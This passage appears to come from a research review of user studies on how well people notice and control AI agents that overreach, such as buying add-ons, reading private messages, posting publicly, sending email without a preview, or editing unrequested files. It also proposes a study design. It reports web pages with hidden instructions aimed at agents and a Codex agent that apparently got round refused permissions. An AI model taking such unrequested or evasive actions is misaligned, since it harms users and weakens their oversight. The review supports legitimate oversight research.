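Yan recorded these preferences by asking eight questions before the simulated day, two for each category. For example, one question about money concerned a small fee needed to finish something the user had requested, and the other concerned "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". Both questions about private information described access that the user had not requested. The answers did not affect what the agent did later, so Yan could compare them with participants' decisions.

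The stated preferences and the approvals are only loosely comparable. No question resembled the airport call, and the other six overreach actions were more specific than the questions about them. Questions about actions outside the user's request also identified them as such, while the prompts during the day did not, and this difference could matter a great deal. One prompt read "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", and participants had to work out for themselves that this was not part of the task.

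In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that matched an earlier answer of "never". Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since $12 of insurance is easier to accept than an unnamed add-on. Others, without the reminder, may not have noticed that they had just objected to that kind of action. Yan acknowledges that the study can't show why people changed their decisions. Adding "you didn't ask for this" to half of the prompts would help explain the changes. If approvals fell sharply, many people had probably not noticed that they hadn't asked for the action, and if approvals barely changed, people had probably known and not minded.

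Participants had at least been told that agents can go beyond their instructions, because five of the eight questions they saw a few minutes before the first prompt described an agent doing so.

### Why most of the rules were "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules, and 114 of them (81%) were "ask". Of the rest, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

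The middle option, "ask", postpones the decision, so it is less cautious than it looks. Of the 245 overreach actions, 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these (67%). "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules blocked 31. The rules worked as written, and 90% of the overreach actions that ran in this group had a participant's explicit approval.

The group was less protected mainly because of these approvals. If its members had approved each prompted action at the same rate as the every-action group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did.

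Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because the rule for sending or publishing covered a reply to a dinner host, a message to a roommate, an invitation to a colleague, the airport call and a public post about travelling. "Never" would have stopped the first three, and "allow" would have let everything through. People who use agents at work seem to reason similarly. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* based permission decisions on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Nobody can know most of these when setting a rule for a whole category.

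The choices about private information are harder to interpret. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any legitimate action, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". But when they set the rule, they couldn't have known that every such action would be overreach, and they could easily have imagined wanting the agent to look up an address in their messages.

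An earlier study suggests that the preference for "ask" is common but that its strength depends on the question. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 203 Americans imagined training a personal assistant of the future. For each piece of data that a tool requested, they could always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and be asked again. They chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so in about 55% of answers they chose to be asked again.

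That leaves roughly 45% that settled the matter in advance, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's study. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues asked about particular data going to a particular tool. Participants chose "always" 68.3% of the time for a music service and 24.8% for a banking tool, a distinction that a single rule about private information can't express. (The two studies differ in other ways as well. Wu and colleagues asked only about sharing data, and they warned participants that the agent or its tools might collect too much.)

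*PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses these data to test whether language models can simulate people's privacy choices, notes that few items got the same verdict from everyone. The same person might also approve sharing their location with one app and refuse it for another. People whose preferences vary like this have good reason to avoid permanent answers.

### A phone call and a public post

Participants' approval of overreach depended heavily on the action:

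| Overreach action | Every action | Automated review | Own rules, when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
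| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

In the every-action group, 30 of the 34 people approved the airport call and 7 approved the public post. So at least 23 people allowed the call and refused the post, and at most 7 approved all the overreach. In the rules group, the same 31 people saw both prompts, because one rule covered both actions. All 31 approved the call and 16 refused the post. Most people in the every-action group, and at least half of those prompted in the rules group, were therefore responding to what the prompts described rather than approving without reading.

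The airport call is the strongest example of an action that people may have approved because they saw it as a useful extra. It costs nothing, and an assistant whose job is to get someone to the airport might well make it. A participant could know that nobody had requested the call and still be glad of it. On this reading, the approvals show that Yan's definition of overreach is stricter than people's own.

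But participants may instead have approved the call without thinking about it, because the prompt sounded helpful. That would also produce an approval rate near 100%. The call might involve giving a stranger the traveller's name and booking details. An attentive supervisor might also have wondered what the call was for, since an airline is a more obvious place to confirm a flight than an airport.

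Posting publicly has a more obvious danger, since it can tell strangers that a home is empty. We can't tell from the low approval rate how many people foresaw this, because some may have refused for other reasons, such as disliking public posts or wanting to write their own. Those who approved may never have thought of burglars, or may have decided that the risk was small because someone else would be at home. The prompt also didn't specify who would see the post, so participants could have pictured different audiences.

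Wu and colleagues' data come closer to separating the two readings. They asked participants to pick out the data an agent would need for a request, and included some unnecessary data in the permission questions. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary, and 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. Misjudging what a task needs was therefore associated with much more sharing, but people also quite often agreed to share data they knew the task didn't require. Both probably happened in Yan's study too, though the proportions could be very different for a phone call or a purchase.

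Wu and colleagues' method shows what is missing from Yan's. For the public post, a researcher would need to ask each participant whether they thought it was part of the task, who they expected to see it, and what they thought could go wrong. Participants who approved the post but couldn't say that strangers would see it, and who withdrew their approval once they learned this, had failed to foresee the consequence, while those who could describe the audience and the risk and still wanted the post had accepted it. The same questions would show whether the people who refused had foreseen a harm or just disliked the idea.

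### The unreported final review

After the simulated day, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each as "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." Yan doesn't report these answers, which are the study's most direct evidence about whether people stood by their approvals.

Yan counted only participants who completed the review. Across the three groups, 386 overreach actions ran, and participants had themselves approved 371 of these a few minutes before reviewing them, so there should be many review answers to count. Someone could probably count them from Yan's research materials, which include participants' records with identifying details removed.

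If participants marked most of the airport calls "Fine with it" and most of the public posts "Not what I wanted", that would suggest interpreting the two approvals differently. Many "Not what I wanted" answers would also suggest that approvals overstate what people want. "Fine with it" would be less informative. The simulation never showed a post leading to a burglary or a call leaking someone's details, so a participant who missed the danger when approving an action could miss it again in the review. People may also defend a choice they have just made. The list left out blocked actions, so it can't show whether anyone regretted refusing something useful.

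Few users get such a review in ordinary work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents had done.

In Yan's post-task questionnaire, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7, covering their sense of control, how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied, effort, uncertainty and willingness to use the interface. They reported high control under all three designs, and none of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the other two. With only 34 to 44 people in each group, though, the study could have missed modest differences.

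Yan concludes that feeling in control did not mean having stronger protection, and the blocking rates support this. But the feeling may not have been mistaken. A participant who knowingly approved the travel insurance was in control of that decision, even though the purchase counts as overreach. The understanding rating may also have been accurate, because each prompt described its action in plain language. Someone can understand that "Allow" will publish a post about their trip without thinking about who might read it, and the rating didn't measure whether participants had considered this.

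People gave these ratings before the final review. A person who felt in control might have given a lower rating after seeing a list of everything the agent had done. The group averages can't show whether those who felt most in control had fewer unwanted actions, but linking each person's rating to their answers in the review would.

### Stakes, labels and later recruits

No participant had money, messages or a home at risk, so they may have been more willing to buy a $25 lounge pass than they would be with their own card. But they may also have been more alert than real users, because supervising the agent was their only job and they had just answered questions about unrequested actions. Overreach also made up 39% of the actions, far more than most users are likely to meet, and people tend to miss more of what they are watching for when it is rare. It is hard to say whether real users would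 approve more overreach or less.

Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and participants never saw the labels. Some of the labels are debatable. Yan classed searching the user's inbox for trip confirmations as necessary and outside all four categories, but reading private messages as overreach. A participant whose rule was "never" access private information therefore still had their inbox searched. Confirming a flight could reasonably count as part of getting someone to the airport.

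The main result doesn't depend on that last label. With the airport call excluded, the rules group still blocked only about 45% of overreach, compared with 68% in the every-action group and 60% in the automated-review group.

Recruitment is a more serious complication. Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Yan then recruited people for the rules group alone, adding 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the every-action group, so the later recruits didn't create the difference. The original imbalance is harder to dismiss, because a split that uneven would occur only about once in 600 attempts if each group had been equally likely. More people may have abandoned the version with rules, in which case those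 who finished it may have been unusual.

The approval rates are also hard to compare, because the other two groups saw prompts for all seven overreach actions, while people in the rules group saw prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules. The 74% approval rate for reading the user's messages therefore excludes people who chose "never" for private information, who would probably have refused.

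This can't account for the whole difference. Even if all 46 overreach actions that the rules had settled in advance had appeared as prompts, and participants had refused every one, the rules group would still have approved 54% of overreach, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Seeing fewer prompts can't explain the difference either, since the automated-review group saw about as many as the rules group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan did not ask them why they approved what they did.

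The rules were also easier to apply in the simulation than they would be in practice, because Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand. In a separate test, a model sorted 120 real tools into categories using their names, descriptions and inputs. A simulated "never" rule based on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

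## Willingness to delegate, regret and beliefs about what agents do

Yan asked people how much say they wanted in what an agent did. A more basic question is whether they would delegate the task at all. Someone who learns that a task is risky should presumably become less willing to delegate it, so a change in willingness might measure awareness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this measure in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, using web pages they had altered to mislead people and agents. Willingness did not reliably change, and the researchers concluded that participants had limited awareness of the risks.

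### Six misleading web pages

Chen and colleagues recruited 39 American adults through Prolific and paid them $3 each. Participants read a short introduction to AI agents, then rated how willing they would be to let one do each of six everyday web tasks, such as checking a flight booking. The scale ran from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing). They then did the tasks themselves and, after each one, rated their willingness to delegate it again.

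No agent took part in the session. Participants played a fictional man called John Davis, whose details included a credit score and a health insurance number, and were instructed to protect his information as they would their own.

Every participant met six kinds of manipulation, one per page. The researchers separately tested six agents, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, on the same pages:

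| What the page did | What counted as falling for it | People | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid instructions to disclose data in a privacy policy | Disclosing data the task didn't need | 35 of 39 | 18% to 74% |
| Asked for irrelevant data, such as a credit score | Entering it | 29 of 39 | 8% to 77% |
| Linked to a phishing page | Entering private data there | 15 of 39 | 0% to 38% |
| Switched on a paid membership in advance | Leaving it on | 30 or 14 of 39 | 74% to 100% |
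| Used emotional appeals to sell a membership | Switching it on | 27 or 26 of 39 | 0% to 3% |
| Included a link that froze the page | Clicking it more than twice | 4 of 39 | 0% to 18% |

(The counts of people follow from the published percentages. Two rows have two counts because the study's table and its text disagree.)

Willingness to delegate did not change significantly from before the task to after it for any of the six manipulations. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may not have been fully aware that the tasks included attacks. That is plausible, since 38 of the 39 accepted the privacy policy that contained the hidden instructions. They also cite the acceptances as a sign of "widespread overtrust in agent outputs", but participants accepted the policy themselves, as people do on most websites, and the session included no agent outputs for them to trust.

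An unchanged rating could also reflect several other states of mind. Suppose the flight page asks for John Davis's credit score. One participant types it in without wondering why an airline would need it. Another finds the question odd but types it in anyway, because the number is fictional and she wouldn't much mind an airline knowing her own. Both rate their willingness at 5 before and after the task, so the ratings don't show whether a participant missed the harm or tolerated it.

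A third participant might leave the field blank and assume that an agent would too. His rating needn't change either, and his assumption would be reasonable, because five of the six agents entered irrelevant data of this kind on at most 26% of the pages, compared with 74% for people. The emotional appeals also hardly ever worked on the agents, so someone who had just bought John Davis an unwanted membership had a good reason to become *more* willing to delegate the task.

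Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out, since filling in a dull form may make people more willing to delegate it, while spotting a trick may make them less willing. Chen and colleagues had no unaltered pages for comparison, so they could not tell how ratings would have changed without a trick. With 39 people, they could also have missed a modest change. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average would have had to fall by about 0.7 points for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and by more after correcting for testing six manipulations.

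The researchers could have narrowed down the explanations by using the study's logs to compare the 29 people who entered the irrelevant data with the 10 who didn't. At least some of those 10 had probably noticed something wrong. It would also have helped to ask participants whether anything on the page seemed unusual, with a question like HAT-Lab's.

People sometimes tolerate failures they know about. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people who often used agents. Participants read a short scenario for each of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced it and how likely they would be to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again about 0.9 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They also considered the failure less serious.

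Perhaps they had learned to deal with the failure. But the survey recruited only active users, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents permanently because of a bad failure. Either way, a high willingness to delegate is poor evidence that someone is unaware of a risk.

### Regret over an email the user had requested

A person can be willing to use an agent and still object strongly to something it did. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw before. The researchers invented the documents and set up a test email account.

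After each task, students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5 and described the "most confusing or risky" aspect. These are the average ratings on three of the scales:

| Task | The agent succeeded | I understood beforehand what it would do | I wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
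| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this in their descriptions, and 18 wanted a preview. One of them, P18, acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written. P18 still thought a person should have reviewed it, "Simply because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

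Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which they define as users' regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, not that it made a mistake. Whether the email counts as overreach is debatable, because P18 had asked for it but apparently meant to see it before it was sent.

P18 agreed to have the email sent before its text was written, and so could know that it would go out without knowing what it would contain. If a researcher had asked P18 "Did you expect this to happen?", as Li and colleagues did in the ConLeash study, P18 would presumably have answered "yes". The researcher would then have recorded the action as expected and missed P18's objection to it.

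The ratings also suggest that wanting an agent to ask first is different from failing to anticipate what it will do. Students wanted the agent to ask first far more strongly for the email than for any other task. Their understanding of what the agent would do was also lowest for the email, but the differences in understanding between tasks could easily have arisen by chance. A sample of 20 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

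In the schedule task, by contrast, the agent's action surprised people but did little harm. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. P13 complained that the agent had not mentioned it. Asking students whether they had expected the action would easily have identified this case.

Delegation regret is less firmly established than the unanimous complaint suggests, because the researchers never asked students whether they regretted anything. They inferred regret from written answers to a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of a task, which presupposes that there was one, and sending without a preview was an obvious thing to name. The claim that the quality of the work wasn't the problem is also weakest for the email, which had the lowest success rating of the five tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email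 was always the first action that students saw the agent take outside the computer.

Mittal and colleagues found a similar preference among experienced users. Participants rated unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, and rated consequential actions taken without asking as much more serious. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and they judged written scenarios.

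At the end of the session, the students rated their agreement with "Prefer to approve important actions" at 4.60 out of 5. This is a clear preference, but nobody had to define "important", and the rating doesn't measure how carefully the students would have read a request. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could have blocked.

The average rating for "Hesitant to use with real personal accounts" was 3.85, with higher ratings meaning more hesitancy. The standard deviation was 1.31, so some students were probably not hesitant at all. None of them ruled out using the agent. Nine would have limited it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would have used it for many everyday tasks. A study that asked only about willingness could have concluded that little had bothered the students.

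The students could object to the email because they saw that it was sent. If OpenClaw had also copied it to a stranger and deleted the record, they would not have known to regret that. Regret therefore can't measure awareness of harms that users never discover.

### Where expectations come from

P18 thought that an agent ought to stop before sending an email, and some people assume that agents already do. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw and similar agents. They ranged from people with little technical knowledge to developers who had deployed agents, and some knew of OpenClaw only through news, tutorials or friends. One interviewee had imagined that the agent would "kind of stop and ask me a lot", but realised during the interview that it might carry on through many steps after a single instruction.

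Twelve of the 16 interviewees recognised that agents were risky in general but had no concrete idea of what a skill could do. Skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and they can involve running code or installing other software. One interviewee didn't know whether to picture a browser extension, a script or "just a smarter prompt", and pointed out that these would carry very different levels of danger.

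Interviewees also had an incomplete idea of what an agent could access. Several thought of files or access keys but overlooked other things, such as browser data, command-line settings and background tasks. Many doubted that they could tell what an agent had changed or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. These are gaps more than mistakes, because a person who has never thought about background tasks has no expectation about them that could prove wrong.

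Much of what the interviewees believed came from other people. Fourteen of the 16 approached agents mainly out of urgency, pressure or social influence, without weighing the security risks. Some would have trusted a skill because it was popular or had a polished tutorial, and others would have relied on a technical friend to set everything up. Even those who knew to isolate an agent from the rest of their computer couldn't always say what this would protect.

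Software practitioners have more direct experience, and they build their expectations mainly from what they can see. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the changes an agent made, and 67.0% said they checked its logs or displayed reasoning. One interviewee reported understanding only the output and other "observable things", not what happened inside the agent.

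This is a sensible way to learn what an agent did, but a weaker guide to what the agent could do next time. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, and it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions, but the practitioners had apparently expected them to do only what the task required.

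People can also become less careful when nothing goes wrong. One interviewee had worried about permission requests at first, but "stopped caring" once they all looked alike. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Summer Yue described the same change after her weeks with a test inbox.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, collected accounts from 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews. One agent ordered two items without telling the user. Another clicked to stop a long screen recording and lost all the footage. A third began operating a user's computer when the user asked a simple question about the weather. The study covered early agents that worked by clicking and typing on the screen, so many of the clumsier errors may since have become rarer.

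Some of these users seem to have expected the agent to fill gaps in an instruction as a person would. A human assistant who wasn't told the quantity or the address would probably ask, but an agent might order far too many items or type "example" into the address field. The user may have foreseen that the agent could buy the wrong thing without realising that leaving out the quantity made this more likely.

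Experience doesn't ensure that users anticipate every failure. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts, sorted the failures that users had reported into 23 types, and based their scenarios on them. In 178 ratings, participants had not experienced the type of failure described, and in 64 of these (36%) they called it implausible. This is close to directly measuring how often users fail to anticipate a problem, although some participants may have meant that the failure was unlikely with their own tools.

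Many participants also trusted instructions. Changing what they told the agent was the most common longer-term remedy they proposed, at 36%. They may have known that instructions can fail, as Yue's did.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are good at revealing beliefs that researchers hadn't thought to ask about. A questionnaire about permission prompts would probably not have revealed that people doubted whether they could get rid of an agent. Interviews also show how a belief leads to a choice, as when someone doesn't inspect a skill because a friend recommended it. One clear case is enough to show that people can reason this way.

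Whether a user is right to assume that OpenClaw will stop and ask depends on its approval settings, which vary from one computer to another. Some of the people Peng and Li spoke to had never used the agent, so they had no settings to compare their assumption with.

The counts are also a poor guide to how common a belief is. Peng and Li's sample was as small as the one in the ConLeash study, and they deliberately chose people with different backgrounds, which affects the counts. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit using words such as "mistake" and "fault", and they define unintended consequences as unanticipated, so their collection can't be used to measure how often users anticipate a harm. It even includes people who feared that an agent would delete their files but didn't report that one had.

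Interviewers can change the beliefs they are studying. One of Peng and Li's interviewees had thought mainly of files and commands until the interviewer mentioned browser passwords and other examples, and then realised "I did not really know where the boundary was." That is good evidence of a gap in what this person had considered, but they gave their later answers knowing more than most users do.

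People also forget agent failures they have experienced. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them for an example of an agent falling short. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant for each type said they had experienced it. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

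The survey's design partly explains the contrast, because it asked for one story and then showed each person five scenarios. Reading a scenario may also have led some people to claim a failure that only loosely matched their experience. Still, an interviewee who offers no story about overreach may not have thought of one.

People also cannot report failures they never noticed. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of private information said they had experienced it. Such leaks may be rare, or users may seldom find out about them. Across the 23 types of failure, participants thought the more serious ones were harder to notice, so counts of remembered failures may be least reliable for the most serious harms.

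A user's first-hand account can leave it unclear what an agent did. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner believed that it had found a way around the refusals, but it may instead have found a way to finish the job that needed no permission. The practitioner couldn't tell which, and the researchers had an interview but no log of the agent's tool calls.

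## Combining the measures in one study

Interviewers usually have a user's account and no log, while Anthropic reported 1,053 decisions and nothing about what the testers thought the command would do. Measuring an awareness gap takes both kinds of evidence from the same people, and the agent studies have mostly collected one or the other. (Two of the teams have a first author called Li. One built ConLeash, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, reported the HAT-Lab experiment.)

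| Study | Question or observation | When | Standard of truth | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash, Li and colleagues | Rating of understanding; "Did you expect this to happen?" | After all tasks | None | Stated |
| HAT-Lab, Li, Dai and colleagues | Whether anything seemed unusual, and what | After using the agent | The planted fault | Stated for a bare "yes", demonstrated for a correct description |
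| Anthropic | Approving or blocking one command | During the task | Anthropic's judgement that the command was dangerous | Demonstrated |
| Yan | Decisions on actions; ratings of control and understanding | During; after | Whether the task required the action (decisions only) | Demonstrated, mixed with preference; stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Willingness to delegate | Before and after each task | None | Stated |
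| Pochampally and colleagues | Concerns; ratings of understanding and of the wish to be asked | Before the session; after each task | None | Stated |
| Wu and colleagues | Which data a task needs; whether to share them | In imagined tasks | The researchers' list of necessary data (first question only) | Demonstrated; stated |
| *Let the Agent Do It?* | Whether practitioners understand and check their agents | In a survey about past use | None | Stated |

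Ranking the three studies by their headline percentages would largely rank how hard the researchers had made the problem to see. HAT-Lab's participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks under the weakest warning, 13.6% of Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, and the people who decided on every action in Yan's simulation blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. The first figure is a share of tasks, the second a share of people and the third a share of actions. Overreach made up 39% of the actions Yan's participants saw, while each of Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described every action in plain words, whereas a HAT-Lab participant could search an inbox carefully and find nothing, because the agent had deleted the evidence.

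The same person could refuse to let an agent post publicly, approve a harmful command forty prompts into a coding session, and say afterwards that the harm had surprised her. If three separate studies each measured one of these responses, she would be classified as aware in the first and unaware in the other two.

### Before the user clicks

A study to measure the gap could borrow most of its parts from these eight. Suppose an agent prepares a quarterly report using email, files and a calendar, and the session contains about 50 permission prompts. The researchers replay recorded tool calls, as the ConLeash team did in six of its tasks, so that every participant faces the same actions and nothing leaves the computer. The 50 prompts would take under seven minutes at about 8 seconds per decision, the pace of Yan's every-action group.

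When the first prompt offering "Always Allow" appears, a randomly chosen group of users write down what could go wrong if they click it. They then rate how likely and how serious each harm would be. They write the list before seeing any examples, because examples could suggest harms they would not have thought of themselves.

Answers need to be specific to show whether users anticipated a particular harm. Before Pochampally and colleagues let their 20 students use OpenClaw, 15 named security and unintended actions as a concern and 14 named the privacy of their files or accounts. These answers don't show whether any student had pictured the agent sending an email without a preview, because "unintended actions" covers almost anything an agent might do wrong.

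Two people who don't know what each user went on to do should therefore sort the listed harms into general ones, such as "privacy", and specific ones, such as "it sends the payroll file to a client". This is manageable, as Pochampally's team sorted 160 pieces of free text into themes with 91% agreement between the two researchers.

The same users also estimate, as a percentage, how likely several events are during the session, such as the agent opening a folder other than the one with the report. The log records which of these events happen. Finally, right after clicking, every user in the study says whether they understood what they had just authorised, which provides the stated understanding used to measure the gap.

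### Rare overreach and its harmless twin

One or two of the 50 actions go beyond the request. That is probably still more than most users would see in a session, but it is much closer to ordinary use than 39%. Each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that uses the same tool and looks much the same on the screen. For example, the agent emails the report to an address that nobody had mentioned, while in the harmless version it emails the report to the accountant's assistant, whom the user had named.

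If users block the second email more often than the first, they are responding to the recipient rather than the word "send". The twin also provides the false-alarm rate that was missing for Anthropic's testers. The researchers place the overreach at a random point in each session to measure fatigue.

The email that upset Pochampally's students was impossible to take back and visible to somebody else. The researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered, and they recommend varying them separately while keeping the stakes constant. For the planted overreach, an agent could permanently delete a private note, which nobody else sees, or post a draft in a shared channel, where the user can take it down. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, so some of the planted actions should leave clearer traces than others.

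Researchers also have to define overreach before the study begins. ConsentBench, the test set that Li and colleagues built for ConLeash, could provide material. It contains 984 sequences of tool calls, 203 of them entirely harmless, and each call is labelled according to whether it should run, prompt the user or be stopped. However, a model wrote the sequences, and the labels follow ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. When the team applied that definition to 50 real sessions from six developers, 291 of 1,435 tool calls (20%) crossed a boundary, but the developers may have been happy with many of those calls.

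The answer key would be better if several people labelled the actions independently. For a different purpose, Yan had three people label 120 tools by what they could do, and they agreed closely (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A model did worse on difficult tools. When Yan had it label ten of them ten times each, its answers varied for five.

As in Yan's study, the log has to record whether each instance of overreach ran under a standing permission, which the user may have misjudged at the start, or whether the user saw it in a prompt and approved it.

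### Pausing for factual questions

Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits in the 1980s, developed a way to test what pilots know while they are flying. The researcher freezes a flight simulator at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the situation, such as where the other aircraft are. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Endsley distinguished perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next, and the questions cover all three.

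The method transfers easily to an agent, because the application has a log and the permission system has rules. The screen goes blank shortly after a decision, and the user answers questions such as these:

- Which file did the agent just ask to send, and to whom?
- What is in that file, and who will be able to read it?
- What could the agent send next without asking you again?

The answers can separate inattention, misunderstanding and indifference, which Anthropic's experiment could not do. A user who gets the first question wrong probably clicked without reading, and one who gets the first right but the second wrong probably didn't know what the file contained. A user who has just approved the action and then gets every question right has probably accepted the risk.

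Pauses have to follow harmless actions as well, or users will soon learn that a blank screen means they have missed something. Even then, users who have been quizzed will expect more questions and may pay closer attention. Only some sessions should include pauses, so that researchers can estimate this effect by comparing how often users block overreach with and without them. Users also answer from memory, so questions about anything more than about a minute old would partly test how well they remember.

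### After the task

At the end, the researchers first ask everyone the neutral question of whether anything the agent did seemed unusual or questionable. Answers from people whose sessions contained only harmless actions show how often users report a problem that wasn't there. Everyone also writes a sentence, whichever answer they gave, so that answering "no" isn't quicker. The researchers count "unsure" separately from "yes", whereas Li, Dai and colleagues combined them.

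The retrospective risk scenarios come last because they describe harms and so reveal what the study is about. The ConLeash team used four events, all of them harmful and possible. A better set has about eight scenarios, half of which describe things the permission doesn't allow. Wu and colleagues used a similar mix, including data the task didn't need in 5 of 20 permission decisions. Some of the possible events should also be harmless.

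For each scenario, users rate from 0% to 100% how sure they are that the agent could do what it describes without another prompt. The permission system's rules determine whether they are right. Someone who thinks agents can do anything will be right about the possible events and wrong about the impossible ones, but would look perfectly informed on a set like ConLeash's.

Users may recognise impossible scenarios because they sound far-fetched. ConLeash's narrower permissions suggest a way to avoid this. Under the usual "Always Allow", an agent can move from a sales folder to the whole home directory without a new prompt, but under ConLeash's option for that folder alone, it would have to ask again. If researchers randomly give each user one of the two permissions, a scenario in which the agent makes this move without asking is possible for half of the users and impossible for the rest. Because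 both groups read the same scenario, how alarming it sounds can't explain a difference in their answers.

### A group that never learns the outcome

A further comparison measures hindsight bias. It is limited to people whose sessions contained only harmless actions, since anyone who has watched the agent overreach already knows that it can. Half of them read that, in another user's session, the agent sent confidential figures to an outsider, and they estimate how likely this would have seemed to them when they clicked "Always Allow". The other half read about the same event as one of several things the agent might do, and judge how likely it is without learning whether it happened.

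If the first half gave an average of 30% and the second half 20% (invented figures), hindsight would have added about 10 points. Both halves have to judge how likely the outcome was, because people can't say whether they expected it until they know what it is. The result applies only to averages, so researchers can't subtract 10 points from one person's answer to find what that person had really expected.

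### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a set of percentages was from what happened. If *f* is the forecast for an event, written as a number from 0 to 1, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A score of zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Suppose a user puts the chance that the agent emails the accountant at 90%, the chance that it opens another folder at 30% and the chance that it emails anyone else at 0%. If all three happen, the score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 1)/3 = 0.50, mostly because of the event the user had ruled out.

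The score has a weakness that matters here. Take a harm that happens in 2 sessions out of 100. A user who has never thought of it, and so gives it 0%, scores 0.020 on average. One who did think of it and guessed 10% scores 0.026, which is worse. For rare harms, then, the score can reward people for not having considered the danger at all. It suits the ordinary events in the session, and it suits the final scenarios, where half of the statements are true. Whether a user foresaw a rare harm is a question for the written lists. (Forecasts of the planted overreach shouldn't go into the score either, because the researchers decided that it would happen.)

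### Comparing what users claim with what they know

The next example is invented. Of 100 users, 80 say they understood a permission, 30 can name what it allows, and 26 do both.

| | Can name what it allows | Cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they understood | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Doesn't say so | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The gap of 50 points is the 54 overconfident people minus the 4 underconfident ones, so it understates how many people misjudged themselves, which was 58. That number can't be calculated from the two totals alone. With 80 claims and 30 right answers, between 50 and 70 people could be overconfident and between 0 and 20 underconfident.

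In the table, 33% of those who claimed to understand could name what the permission allowed, compared with 20% of those who didn't claim to. If claims were unrelated to knowledge, 24 of the 80 people who made them would have been right, and 26 were. A claim to understand is therefore almost worthless as a sign of understanding in this example. The 50-point gap doesn't imply this, because it would be just as large if all 30 right answers had come from people who claimed to understand.

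McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether overconfidence is more common than underconfidence by more than chance would explain. It uses only the people whose two answers disagree:

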